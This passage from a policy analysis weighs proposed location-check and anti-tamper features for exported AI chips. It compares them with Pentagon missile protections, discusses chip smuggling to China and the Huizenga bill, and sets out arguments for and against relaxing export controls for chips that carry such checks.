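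Upkeep also needs a plan, because someone has to run the landmark servers, replace stolen keys and fix flaws for as long as the chips are useful. Huizenga's text requires yearly reviews only until about five years after the bill becomes law. A chip sold in the fourth year could still be running well after the last review.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Secret methods make less sense for chips than for missiles. AI chips are sold around the world, so an attacker can buy a dozen and ruin them one by one while working out how to defeat the protections. Foreign buyers also want to know that a location check is not a hidden off switch. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and shutdown functions in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had them. Publishing a governance feature's design while keeping its keys secret would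 give buyers some reassurance and let outside researchers look for mistakes.

Because the Pentagon has fewer items to protect, it can also station guards beside a few important systems and investigate a single damaged missile. A chipmaker with a million chips abroad has to automate nearly everything, including deciding which alarms to investigate. If 1 percent of those chips missed a check each month for innocent reasons, officials would have 10,000 new cases to sort out every month.

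Delay is also worth less, because a chip rule has to hold for as long as the chip is useful. Suppose attackers need 18 months to find a software flaw in a chip with a useful life of five years. The rule then holds for 30 percent of that time, and it may never hold for the next model if that model has the same flaw. The manufacturer can fix the flaw in chips that stay connected, but smugglers will keep theirs offline. The 18 months are useful mainly if someone uses them to design a better check or find out where chips are disappearing.

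### The case for and against the features

Supporters can point to how little the government now knows about where exported chips go. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that the United States exports its most important chips and then loses track of them. According to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman 2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he believed smugglers were taking computers containing Nvidia chips into China. Even a check that a skilled laboratory could defeat would catch careless smugglers and make others spend money to get around it.

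The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that location checks would let American companies export more chips, because officials would no longer have to choose between broad bans and widespread smuggling. The Pentagon makes the same argument for anti-tamper. The Action Fund also points to working prototypes of location checks on Nvidia chips.

Critics have compared the plan for location checks to the Clipper chip, the government's failed encryption chip of the 1990s. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund answers that Clipper was a secret government program for reading private messages, while companies would run the location checks and could not use them to see a customer's work. This is a good answer on privacy, but Clipper also had a design flaw that an outsider soon found, and a location check could have one too.

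The sceptics' best argument is that a weak check could be worse than none if officials trust it. Huizenga's text calls for Commerce to recommend where it could relax export controls for chips that have security mechanisms. Suppose the United States exports 100,000 chips to a region and smugglers divert 10 percent, or 10,000. If officials then allow 300,000 because the chips have location checks, the number of smuggled chips will rise unless the diversion rate falls to about 3.3 percent. Even if the rate halved to 5 percent, smugglers would get 15,000 chips.

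Sceptics can also argue that the anti-tamper program offers little reassurance, since after more than 25 years there is no public case of its protection holding against a capable state. Location checks may also fail to prevent some of the largest losses, because a buyer that controls a chip's design can leave the check out. Huawei, for example, allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

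Both sides could test the argument about weak checks cheaply. Commerce could require the checks on chips it already allows to be exported, pay laboratories to try to defeat the checks, and count how many chips stop responding. This would give it some evidence about the diversion rate before it decides whether to allow more exports.
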